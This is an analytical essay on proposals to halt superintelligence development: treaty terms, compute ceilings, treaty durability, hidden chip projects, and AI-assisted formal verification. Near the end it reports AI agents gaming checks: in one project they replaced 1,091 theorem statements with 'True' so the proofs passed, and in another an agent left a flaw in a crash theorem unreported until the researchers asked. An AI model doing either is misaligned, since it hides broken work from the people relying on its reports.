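|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | No end date; "potentially decades" | The United States and China, by consensus |
| 2025 Statement | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody named |
| PauseAI | Until people can build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control | An international agency, which approves each large training run |
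| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | National governments first, then international institutions |

Scher and his colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt:

- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single, globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

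World leaders could add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The parties would review the agreement every three years, but either the American or Chinese government could block any change. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other states could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to keep it from building superintelligence.

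The Statement's signatories want the ban to stay until both conditions are met, but they do not say that it must be lifted then. ControlAI's plan says its first measures should prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years if governments carry them out well. ControlAI does not present that figure as an estimate of how long safety research will take.

PauseAI describes its condition in several ways. Its October 2024 proposal would allow general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone can guarantee their safety, and would never allow them to be trained if alignment proves unsolvable. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* gives the condition in one place as a broad consensus that developers know how to proceed safely, and in another as the point when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". Scientists might reach a consensus long before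 anyone has a proof. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes a further version, in which a large enough coalition of countries could veto the use of a superhuman AI even if it were safe, but the October 2024 proposal includes no such veto.

### What researchers could still do

MIRI's draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The parties would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of older models that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ceiling is lower than what companies had already used. PauseAI's ceiling is ten times higher, at 10²⁵, but its proposal also covers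 any model that developers expect to surpass GPT-4.

Under both proposals, people could keep using narrow AI, for example to diagnose cancer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also lets people keep running existing general models, and encourages research on medicine, climate and robots for specific tasks. It bans research on better AI chips and research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

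The ban on research is essential to a long halt. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

operations after t years. This falls below 10²², where nobody has to report the run, in a little over four years. After ten years it is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single Nvidia H100 chip at its full theoretical speed could complete in under five hours. The trend may not last that long, but a limit on computing alone would clearly wear out well before a halt of several decades ended. One invention can also do the work of years. The transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

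Most work on formal guarantees could continue under the draft treaty, but anyone who wanted to retrain a frontier model to make its behaviour easier to verify would have to stay below 10²³ operations or ask for an exemption. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for safety evaluations and other work it considered safe. The draft might also ban the "more mathematical AI" that Scott Alexander hopes for, because it restricts research on any design that could lead to superintelligence, not only on today's neural networks.

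The draft also assumes that existing models are fairly harmless to run. In 2025 it said that such models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. A year later Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, inspectors would have to check what people use existing models for as well as whether anyone is training new ones. The draft warned that such checks would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

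### What the halt is meant to produce

MIRI's researchers name problems to solve but don't propose a method for solving them. In the draft's fifth stage, "Solving for ASI" (artificial superintelligence), the world works on alignment, misuse, economic upheaval and the concentration of power, and the researchers expect this list to change as people learn more. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a short pause in which governments prepare a stable long-term moratorium. During the moratorium, researchers would come to understand AI systems well enough to solve the safety problems with confidence. Formal proof is one possible route to this, but the draft's conditions don't require it.

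ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* is more specific. In its last phase, researchers develop a science of intelligence and a way to measure it (a metrology), then engineer AI that is safe by design. A metrology would be useful well before the halt ended. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what an AI can do instead of how much computing went into it, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it. Safe design might not involve proofs, since engineers design safe bridges using calculations, tests and generous margins.

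Of the four, only PauseAI makes provable safety a condition for restarting. It doesn't set out a research programme for achieving it, but it would let the international agency approve some larger training runs so that researchers could learn from them. As a fallback, PauseAI suggests using other technologies to make people more intelligent, but it doesn't estimate how long that would take. The Statement doesn't name any research, so any method that convinced scientists would satisfy it.

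The condition for ending the halt could change its length by decades. If "provably safe" requires a general gatekeeper, even advocates of formal guarantees give no date for building one. If a long record of successful tests is enough, the halt might end much sooner, though with weaker evidence of safety.

### Why not set a date

Scher (2025) said in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that people might need a lot of time to learn how to develop AI safely, and that it was unclear how much. The case for a halt with no end date is based on this uncertainty.

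Suppose the work is equally likely to take 5, 15 or 40 years. A 15-year halt is the right length if the work takes 15 years. If the work takes 5, the halt withholds the benefits of AI for ten years after researchers have finished, and if it takes 40, the halt ends 25 years too soon. Any other fixed length is also wrong in at least two of the three cases, while a halt that ends when the work is done is the right length in all three.

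PauseAI also argues that during a fixed pause, less careful companies could catch up with the leaders and be ready to race when the pause ended. Catching up would gain them much less if nobody could restart without showing that a system is safe.

Governments could renew a fixed term, but it would lapse if they couldn't agree to extend it, whereas a conditional halt would continue unless they agreed to lift it. Scher and his colleagues prefer a conditional halt. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might also be too short, and that leaders can always shorten a long halt if the problem turns out to be easier than expected.

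All this assumes that people can tell when the condition holds. Suppose reviewers meet every three years and have a 5 per cent chance each time of wrongly declaring success. If the work takes 40 years, they meet 13 times before it is finished, and the chance they never make this mistake is 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent. Requiring both the United States and China to agree makes a premature restart less likely, but it also lets either country prolong the halt for political reasons after the work is done.

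A further difficulty is that a record of success in alignment has to come from models that the parties allow, and Nora Belrose objected that weaker models may teach researchers little about stronger ones. PauseAI would approve larger training runs only if someone could assure their safety, but researchers may need those runs to learn how to do that. Regulators might exempt one use, such as balancing a power grid, from the general halt if it had a domain gatekeeper, which doesn't require anyone to trust the AI.

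### The costs that the advocates accept

Scher and his colleagues list the main drawbacks of their own plan. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments would also track researchers and concentrate chips in monitored buildings, and they could abuse these powers.

They respond to the last point that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. This argument supports a halt only if governments use the time to prevent such a concentration of power, since otherwise the halt just postpones it.

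Supporters of a long halt justify its costs by the size of the danger. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere act on risks hundreds of times less likely. However, the survey measures opinion, and the respondents disagree widely.

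In the 2023 debate, a critic of indefinite pauses replied that delay also leads to deaths, because advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing. The weight of this objection depends on how much one values people alive now relative to those who may live later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, one per cent of that is 10 million. The critic objected that this calculation treats people alive today as replaceable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that delay harms people alive today but makes a more modest case that governments should be able to slow AI if the evidence of danger grows, which it calls "building the brakes".

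### A halt that nobody lifts

According to PauseAI, Bostrom also fears that concern about AI could one day go too far, though he doesn't think it has yet. AI development might become taboo or illegal everywhere. People would then never get its benefits, and some other disaster that AI could have prevented might destroy them.

PauseAI replies by stating in advance when development should resume and by proposing to ban only the largest general models. Setting a condition for resuming helps only if it can be met. If the sceptics are right that nobody can model the world well enough to prove a general AI safe, a halt that lasts until there is such a proof would be permanent. MIRI's conditions carry less of this risk because they require expert agreement and a good record rather than certainty.

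The 2023 critic thought that even a temporary pause might become permanent. Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Scientists did soon lift their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But the critic doubted that companies could prove an AI safe within decades, or perhaps centuries, and thought that the growing overhang would make governments more afraid to restart. The critic gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

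The critic's main objection was about enforcement. Based on the computing power of the human brain, training an AI of human ability may eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft sets its ceiling at the same number of operations, so with good enough algorithms, a training run that inspectors are allowed to approve could one day produce such an AI. Even if governments made chips ten times as expensive, the usual fall in the price of computing would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. The critic argued that to keep the halt going after that, governments would probably need a global police state that watched ordinary computers and suppressed the exchange of ideas.

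The draft proposes banning research on better chips and algorithms to keep prices from falling. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview and monitor. But it also estimates that millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI, and small groups might make discoveries on common hardware. Someone who replied to the critic thought that people and states would give up a pause rather than accept totalitarian rule. If so, a police state is less likely, but the halt might end before its condition is met.

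## How long an agreement between states would hold

Any pause that the United States and China agree to can end before its condition is met, because either country can leave. The term written into a treaty is therefore a poor guide to how long the treaty will last.

In a supplement on how the deal might decline, one of Plan A's authors estimated a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Another of Plan A's authors rounds this to 50 per cent. The figure is one person's judgement. Because it includes serious impairment as well as collapse, an agreement that fails by this definition might still restrain its members for a while.

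### From ten years to other lengths

If the risk is the same every year, a 50 per cent chance of surviving ten years means that the chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/10).

The yearly risk is then about 6.7 per cent. Using 48 per cent instead of 50 hardly changes the curve.

The risk may change over time, however. Some agreements are better made than others, and nobody can be sure at the signing which kind they have. Suppose half of all agreements are fragile, with a yearly risk of 20 per cent, and half are sturdy, with a yearly risk of 1 per cent. About half of them still survive ten years, but about nine in ten of the survivors are sturdy, so the average risk has fallen. The risk could also rise, for example because better algorithms make cheating easier. If it rises in proportion to the agreement's age, and the chance of surviving ten years is still one half, the chance of surviving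 t years is 0.5^((t/10)²).

| Length | Constant risk | Falling risk (fragile and sturdy agreements) | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 87% | 81% | 97% |
| 5 years | 71% | 64% | 84% |
| 10 years | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 20 years | 25% | 41% | 6% |
| 30 years | 12.5% | 37% | 0.2% |

All three curves fit the ten-year estimate. They also give similar chances of an agreement lasting two years, but their chances of it lasting thirty years range from better than one in three to one in 500. The ten-year estimate is therefore not enough to judge a halt lasting decades, because the result depends on how the risk of collapse changes over time. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a complete and permanent pause would "almost certainly" fall apart within a few years or decades.

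Friedman gives reasons to expect a high risk of an agreement failing both early and late in its life. Near the start, Plan A would have to account for about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years. Yet according to the project's own assessment, many of the systems needed for inspection do not exist, and core work on them has not begun or is behind schedule. Later, monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but it can't give the state a reason to stay once technology, leaders and the balance of power have changed. An agreement signed in early 2029 would face American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 before it was ten years old.

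He also doubts that there is a bargain both sides would accept. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. Such an agreement might be more durable, but it would take longer to develop into one that could hold back frontier AI.

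### The record of arms control

Arms-control treaties are a check on the estimate. The table shows how many years each one operated before it expired or a main party suspended it or withdrew.

| Agreement | Took effect | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1970 | Still in force | 56 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (missile defences) | 1972 | The United States withdrew in 2002 | 30 |
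| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 1988 | The United States withdrew in 2019 | 31 |
| START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 1994 | Expired on schedule in 2009 | 15 |
| New START (its successor) | 2011 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | 12 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | The United States withdrew in 2018 | 2 |

These six agreements had four breakdowns in a combined 146 years, a rate of 2.7 per cent a year. At that rate, 76 per cent of agreements would last at least ten years. Excluding the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the rate is 4.4 per cent and the ten-year figure is 63 per cent. Both ten-year figures are better than the estimate for Plan A, but six famous agreements are not a fair sample, and the count excludes slower forms of decline.

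Three of the four breakdowns happened between 2018 and 2023, which suggests that conditions have worsened. In *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, Messmer (2026) writes that over the past 20 years the United States and Russia have both ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of treaties. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) adds the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which ended in 2023. The INF Treaty broke down even though it had no expiry date.

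Good inspections did not save these agreements either. The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* argues that arms control broke down because states chose to leave, not because the system had stopped working. That supports Friedman's point about monitoring. But inspections may still affect whether states sign at all. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that the most durable inspection systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. Fear of superintelligence could create those conditions again, if both governments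 felt it at the same time.

New START shows that an agreement can be seriously impaired without collapsing. After Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, it said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but inspections did not resume. The Atlantic Council (2026) describes the treaty as a "hollow shell" from then until it expired in February 2026. Before the expiry, the Quincy Institute suggested that the US and Russian presidents could informally keep the limits while negotiators worked on a replacement. Without inspections, an AI agreement would be worth much less than New START was. Satellites can count missile silos without anyone's permission, but while they can also detect a large data centre, they cannot show whether it is training a forbidden model.

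The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longest, partly because most members promised only not to acquire weapons they had never had, while five nuclear powers kept theirs. Its initial term was 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments accepted international inspectors because they were convinced of the danger of nuclear war. He notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. An AI halt would be more like START because it would restrict the leading states themselves, and it would also require them to give up a profitable technology.

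AI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways. NIPP objects that arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, energy and skilled people. AI can also speed up its own development, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country enrich the other half. In one respect AI is easier to control, because a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, while any given part of a uranium centrifuge is usually available from at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian company. ASML makes only about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, so inspectors have few sales to follow.

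### Terms for leaving

A treaty's exit terms can make a breakdown more or less likely. Finke surveyed eight treaties and related agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies a condition that would end it entirely; they mainly set out how a single member can withdraw. For AI, he recommends an initial fixed period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and a member could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances.

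A fixed term has the advantage that everyone can tell when it is over, but it also lets companies prepare to race and gives opponents of the limits a date on which to focus their lobbying. An agreement with no exit may be even less stable, because a government that changes its mind might break the rules in secret instead of leaving openly.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest builders have finished such a facility in about four months, so a member that had to give longer notice might fall behind before it was free to respond. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires 12 months' notice. This gives the remaining members more time to persuade the departing member to stay or to prepare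 for its exit, but it also gives a worried government a stronger motive to start cheating before it leaves.

Both figures depend on what a departing state can do. Finke assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so a state that broke the agreement would mainly harm its own reputation. Under Plan A, either country could switch off the other's chips by withholding its coded messages, so leaving would do a state far more harm.

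### How better algorithms wear out a limit

An agreement that limits computing power can also fail while everyone obeys it, because better algorithms gradually allow more capable AI to be trained with the same computing power. Finke adds that better training data has the same effect.

Suppose the ceiling is a hundredth of what it would take to train a dangerous system today. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of a every year, a margin of M lasts

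t = ln M / ln a

years. The Centre for Future Generations puts the improvement at about threefold a year, the same rate that the draft treaty uses. The rate could be higher if AI speeds up research on algorithms, so the table shows how long a hundredfold margin lasts at this rate and at two faster ones. It also shows the effect of an agreement that halves the pace, so that researchers need two years for each improvement they would otherwise make in one.

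| Fall in computing needed each year | Margin at full pace | Margin at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Sixteenfold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

People disagree about how far an agreement could slow this research. In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one participant doubted that regulation could slow it by more than half, and gave a hypothetical example with plausible delays. An Indian company develops a new training method that makes its model subtly more capable. American regulators, who have a staff of 200 and many other complaints to handle, need months to decide whether to object. By then, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it.

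The pause could last longer if about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, as another participant claimed. If a ban on large experiments stopped all of that progress but left the other tenth untouched, a hundredfold margin at the threefold rate would last 42 years instead of 4.2. Halving the pace of research would instead give a pause of roughly eight years. Both estimates of how much research would slow come from opinions in a discussion thread, so this is one of the weakest parts of any forecast.

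Plan A aims to slow algorithmic progress by law and by making research public, which would reduce the profit from secret discoveries. One of its authors has since accepted that the slowdown would have to come mostly from the law. A critic in the discussion wants secrecy instead, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. That might slow research more, but outsiders would know less about which methods are dangerous.

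The parties could also keep lowering the ceiling. To offset a threefold yearly improvement, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more computers, including some that universities and ordinary businesses use. New hardware could undermine even this plan. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thinks analog machines may be able to run today's leading models on about 20 watts by 2030–2035, if engineers can scale up what now works in the laboratory.

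### Hidden chips

The parties also have to worry about covert projects. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, so up to 1.5 per cent might stay hidden. The group's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert 0.5 per cent of the world's total computing power. In the scenario, China holds 8 per cent of that total before the deal, so the diverted share would be about 6 per cent of China's own chips.

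The scenario's covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the start of 2029 the world has about 200 million, with roughly half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has one chip for every 200 in open research. The AI Futures Project calculates that the covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

That estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve and how many of the improvements reach the covert project. If the project could use every improvement, a threefold yearly gain would make up for a 200-fold shortage of chips in 4.8 years. At half that pace, it would take 9.6 years. The hidden chips could then do as much as all the research chips of 2029, which might or might not be enough for an intelligence explosion. An agreement that did not slow algorithmic progress would therefore probably hold off a dangerous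 covert project for less than the full decade.

Plan A puts the chance that the covert project in its scenario stays undetected and wins at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader objects that China might sign the deal and cheat even if its covert project would probably fail, because it might gain from slowing the United States. One of Plan A's authors gives a higher figure, about 20 per cent, for the chance that a covert project either overtakes the legal ones or forces them to abandon their schedule.

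The same author thinks breakdown is the greater danger overall. If the two risks over ten years are 50 and 20 per cent and are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 40 per cent. They may well be connected, though, since evidence of a covert project would be a good reason to leave the agreement.

One participant in the discussion believed that AI chips mostly fail after about five years. If so, a covert project lasting ten years would have to replace all its chips at least once while inspectors watched the factories. The participant also thought that spies had more than a 70 per cent chance of finding such a project. In the scenario, new technology, including reliable lie detectors, makes both sides confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

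### Limits based on breakout time

The Iran deal suggests another way to set a limit. Its negotiators wanted Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to get enough material for a bomb, to stay at a year or more so that other countries could notice a violation and respond. In September 2026 one writer proposed a similar rule for AI. The parties would set the limits so that even a skilled and well-funded team that broke them would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous system, meaning one that could improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack.

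The proposal asks for a breakout time of two to three years because nobody can predict AI progress precisely. If that estimate were far too high, governments might still have about a year. The parties could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by letting each organisation own fewer chips. Permitting a more capable model but half as many chips might leave it unchanged. If someone published a more efficient algorithm, the authority in charge would tighten one of the limits, because such improvements would make a fixed limit less effective over time.

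Limits on new models alone may no longer be enough to guarantee a breakout time of two to three years. The writer thinks fully autonomous self-improvement is only one to two years away at the present pace, and therefore wants companies to destroy the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of their most capable systems, including GPT-6. But the best open models are only six to eight months behind, and anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies. Going back to those models would raise the breakout time to between one and a half and a little under three years. The low end of that range is under two years, so governments would also have to restrict chips to be sure of reaching the target.

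With a much longer breakout time, an agreement could keep delaying dangerous AI for years after it collapsed. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a participant proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. The participant expected that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again. On that estimate, an agreement that failed after five years would delay dangerous AI by at least 15 years and leave no overhang of unused chips. The plan would be enormously expensive, and the AI Futures Project replied that it would make covert projects more important. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might give a large one if the world had dismantled its chip industry.

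## How much AI shortens the work and whether a pause removes that help

A pause agreement that holds for five or ten years is long enough only if formal safety guarantees can be built in that time. Advocates of these guarantees expect AI to do most of the work, but a pause would restrict AI. How much that would slow the work depends on which tasks AI already does well and which still have to wait for people or measurements.

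### What proofs cost before AI

Two systems, seL4 and CompCert, are the usual benchmarks for how much labour it takes to verify software. seL4 is a kernel that keeps the programs on a computer apart and controls their access to the hardware. CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves what each program does. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists the labour each required alongside figures for smaller projects.

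| System | Size | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof together | 3 |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines of code and proof together | 0.5 |

The proof took 11 of seL4's 13 person-years, and the team spent nine more on its tools. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. The first is that one sentence can state what a correct compiler does, while a correct kernel needs a long specification. The second is that a compiler works in separate stages, each with its own proof, while the parts of a kernel depend on one another. Skilled labour was also scarce. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods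 worldwide.

In DARPA's HACMS programme, professional attackers tested the results of this labour. Before the engineers started, the attackers had six weeks with each vehicle. They found serious flaws in all of them and took control of a small quadcopter in flight. The engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, partly in languages that rule out common errors, and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and all the source code, but could not break in.

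In the next phase, seL4 separated the critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application. The attackers received full control of the Linux side and attacked from it while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working. They couldn't break out of the Linux side on Boeing's helicopter either.

The tests excluded physical access and assumed the hardware was correct. The engineers did not try to prove all the software correct, because protecting the critical parts was enough.

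### Proofs in mathematics and in small programs

The largest proofs AI has produced are in mathematics. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues had 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents finished within a week and cost no more than the estimated salaries of a team of experts. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a 2.8-million-line Lean proof of a famous theorem about three-dimensional shapes. Three AI engineers and a group of mathematicians began preparing the proof in May 2026, and AI subscriptions and servers cost about $25,000.

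People still did much of the work on definitions. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), mathematicians chose the definitions and target results, and agents wrote all the Lean code. For *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), experts spent about six person-months on one textbook and rewrote roughly 30 per cent of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems.

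These successes are only indirect evidence about software. Mathematicians have usually agreed on what a theorem says long before anyone formalises it, but a program's users may never have written down their requirements.

Benchmarks of verified code leave out this difficulty by supplying the specification. In DafnyBench, a model must restore missing hints that the checker needs to verify a program in the language Dafny. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model's success rate rose from about 68 to about 89 per cent with newer models. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) sets the harder task of writing both the program and its proof. Models succeeded on 82.2 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 per cent in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 26.8 per cent in Lean. The Lean score is probably low mostly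 because the models were trained on mathematics instead of proofs about code. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

### Proofs about real systems

Four projects in 2026 used AI on larger systems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*) trained a small model to prove theorems from the seL4 project. Paraskevopoulou (*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to prove one stage of a compiler correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*) verified xv6, a small kernel used in university teaching. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*CompCert4Lean*) moved the core of CompCert from Rocq, its original proof system, to Lean.

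| Project | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems from seL4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.67% of 660 theorems proved | People had written the theorems, definitions and supporting results |
| One compiler stage (Paraskevopoulou) | About 7,800 lines of proof in about 96 hours | Guidance, review and an earlier human proof as a template |
| The xv6 kernel (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | Proof about 6,657 lines of code in 102 days | 6,058 prompts, and the design of the main abstractions |
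| CompCert in Lean (Wang and colleagues) | All 4,908 listed proofs in about six weeks | 1,071 messages from one expert, three of them with technical direction |

The earlier best result on seL4 came from GPT-4, which proved 27.06 per cent of a different set of 340 theorems. Human experts had spent several months on the template for the compiler stage. Paraskevopoulou reports that an earlier attempt to write the new proof by hand had stalled because it was too complex and time was short.

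The xv6 project gives the best rough comparison with seL4. If its two authors did nothing else for 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, or 0.56 person-years, about a twentieth of the 11 person-years that seL4's proof took. But seL4 is a kernel for practical use, and its proofs cover more, including a guarantee that separated programs cannot leak data to each other. The xv6 proof also doesn't guarantee that a program will ever finish. It is harder in that it covers several processor cores running at once, but it benefited from many years of better tools. Given these differences, the comparison makes a twentyfold gain plausible for this kind of proof but doesn't measure it.

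The six weeks spent on the CompCert port also cannot be compared with the three person-years spent on the original, because the agents had a finished proof to follow. The team's next experiment is better evidence that AI can do new work. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of running time to make the compiler produce faster programs without losing its guarantee. With no further human input, the model designed three new optimisations and proved them correct. Across 29 test programs, execution time was 11.7 per cent lower than with the original CompCert.

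AI also makes verified software easier to maintain. Any change to xv6 alters the compiled program and can break proofs throughout the project. Each time proofs broke, an agent repaired them within several hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human specialists would have been willing to make these repairs after every change.

### What people still have to state and measure

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem states what people intended. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between an informal request and a program's precise behaviour the "intent gap". In the CompCert port, the first review found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to the single word "True". Lean had accepted the files because such theorems are trivial to prove, even though they guarantee nothing. Wang and colleagues then had agents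 compare every definition and statement with the original over 11 rounds. This review and repair used about 59 per cent of the recorded AI text processing, compared with about 27 per cent for the proofs.

That team had a correct original to compare with, which a new project lacks. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports finding 14 specification errors in a check of 300 small programming problems. Nine of those errors already had a valid proof of the wrong statement, and only human review caught them. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software with machine-checked proofs, but one encryption routine had a defect because its specification did not match the published standard. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications, which would help with encryption but not where no standard exists.

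Kaashoek and Zeldovich found agents good at filling in proofs but poor at inventing the concepts that make a proof manageable. The agents described every file operation in terms of raw disk blocks, until their specifications became too long and fragile to use. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to insist on definitions of a file and a directory. In another case, a theorem about crashes was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but they learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

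Nobody has to read the project's 1.6 million lines of proof and supporting code, but the meaning of its main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and another 21,212 lines that describe the processor. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions like these as AI takes over the proofs.

The description of the processor also has to match real processors. To check this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on a circuit board, an emulator and a simulated chip, and proved that their model allowed each result they saw. Passing these tests does not rule out a mismatch. A failed proof had already exposed an error in the official processor model, which let one core restore a memory entry that another had deleted. CompCert had a similar weakness. Researchers who tested compilers with random programs found bugs in CompCert's unverified first stage and in its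 model of the hardware, but none in its verified middle stages after about six years of processor time.

The xv6 project started from an official model of a human-designed machine. A gatekeeper for a power grid needs a model of weather, ageing equipment and customers, which have no official description, so measurement and field trials will take up a larger share of the work than they did for xv6.

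### A ten-year project with faster proofs

Suppose a project would take ten years without AI, with six years of proof and four of modelling and experiment. If AI makes proof *a* times as fast and the rest *b* times as fast, the project takes

T = 6/a + 4/b

years. A twentyfold gain on proof alone cuts it to 4.3 years. No gain on proof alone can cut it below 4, because the modelling and experiments still take that long. Going from a twentyfold to a two-hundredfold gain would save only about three months, whereas doubling the speed of the other work would save two years.

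The result depends heavily on how the ten years divide.

| Share of proof in the original ten years | Proof 20 times as fast | Modelling and experiment also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 60% | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 8.1 years | 4.1 years |

These shares are illustrative. A verified component probably belongs near the top of the table and a general gatekeeper near the bottom, because so much of the work on a gatekeeper would be describing people and the physical world.

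The two kinds of work overlap, since a quick proof attempt can improve a specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked an agent to prove a rough specification they expected to be wrong, because the point where the proof failed showed them what to correct. Faster proof therefore also speeds up some of the modelling, but not measurements or field trials.

### What a pause gains when the tools stand still

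The AI progress that shortens the project also brings closer the dangerous systems the project is meant to guard against. Suppose those systems would arrive in two years without a pause, today's tools make proof 20 times as fast, and new models a year from now double the speed of modelling and experiment. The 60 per cent project would then take 2.65 years and finish about eight months after the dangerous systems arrive.

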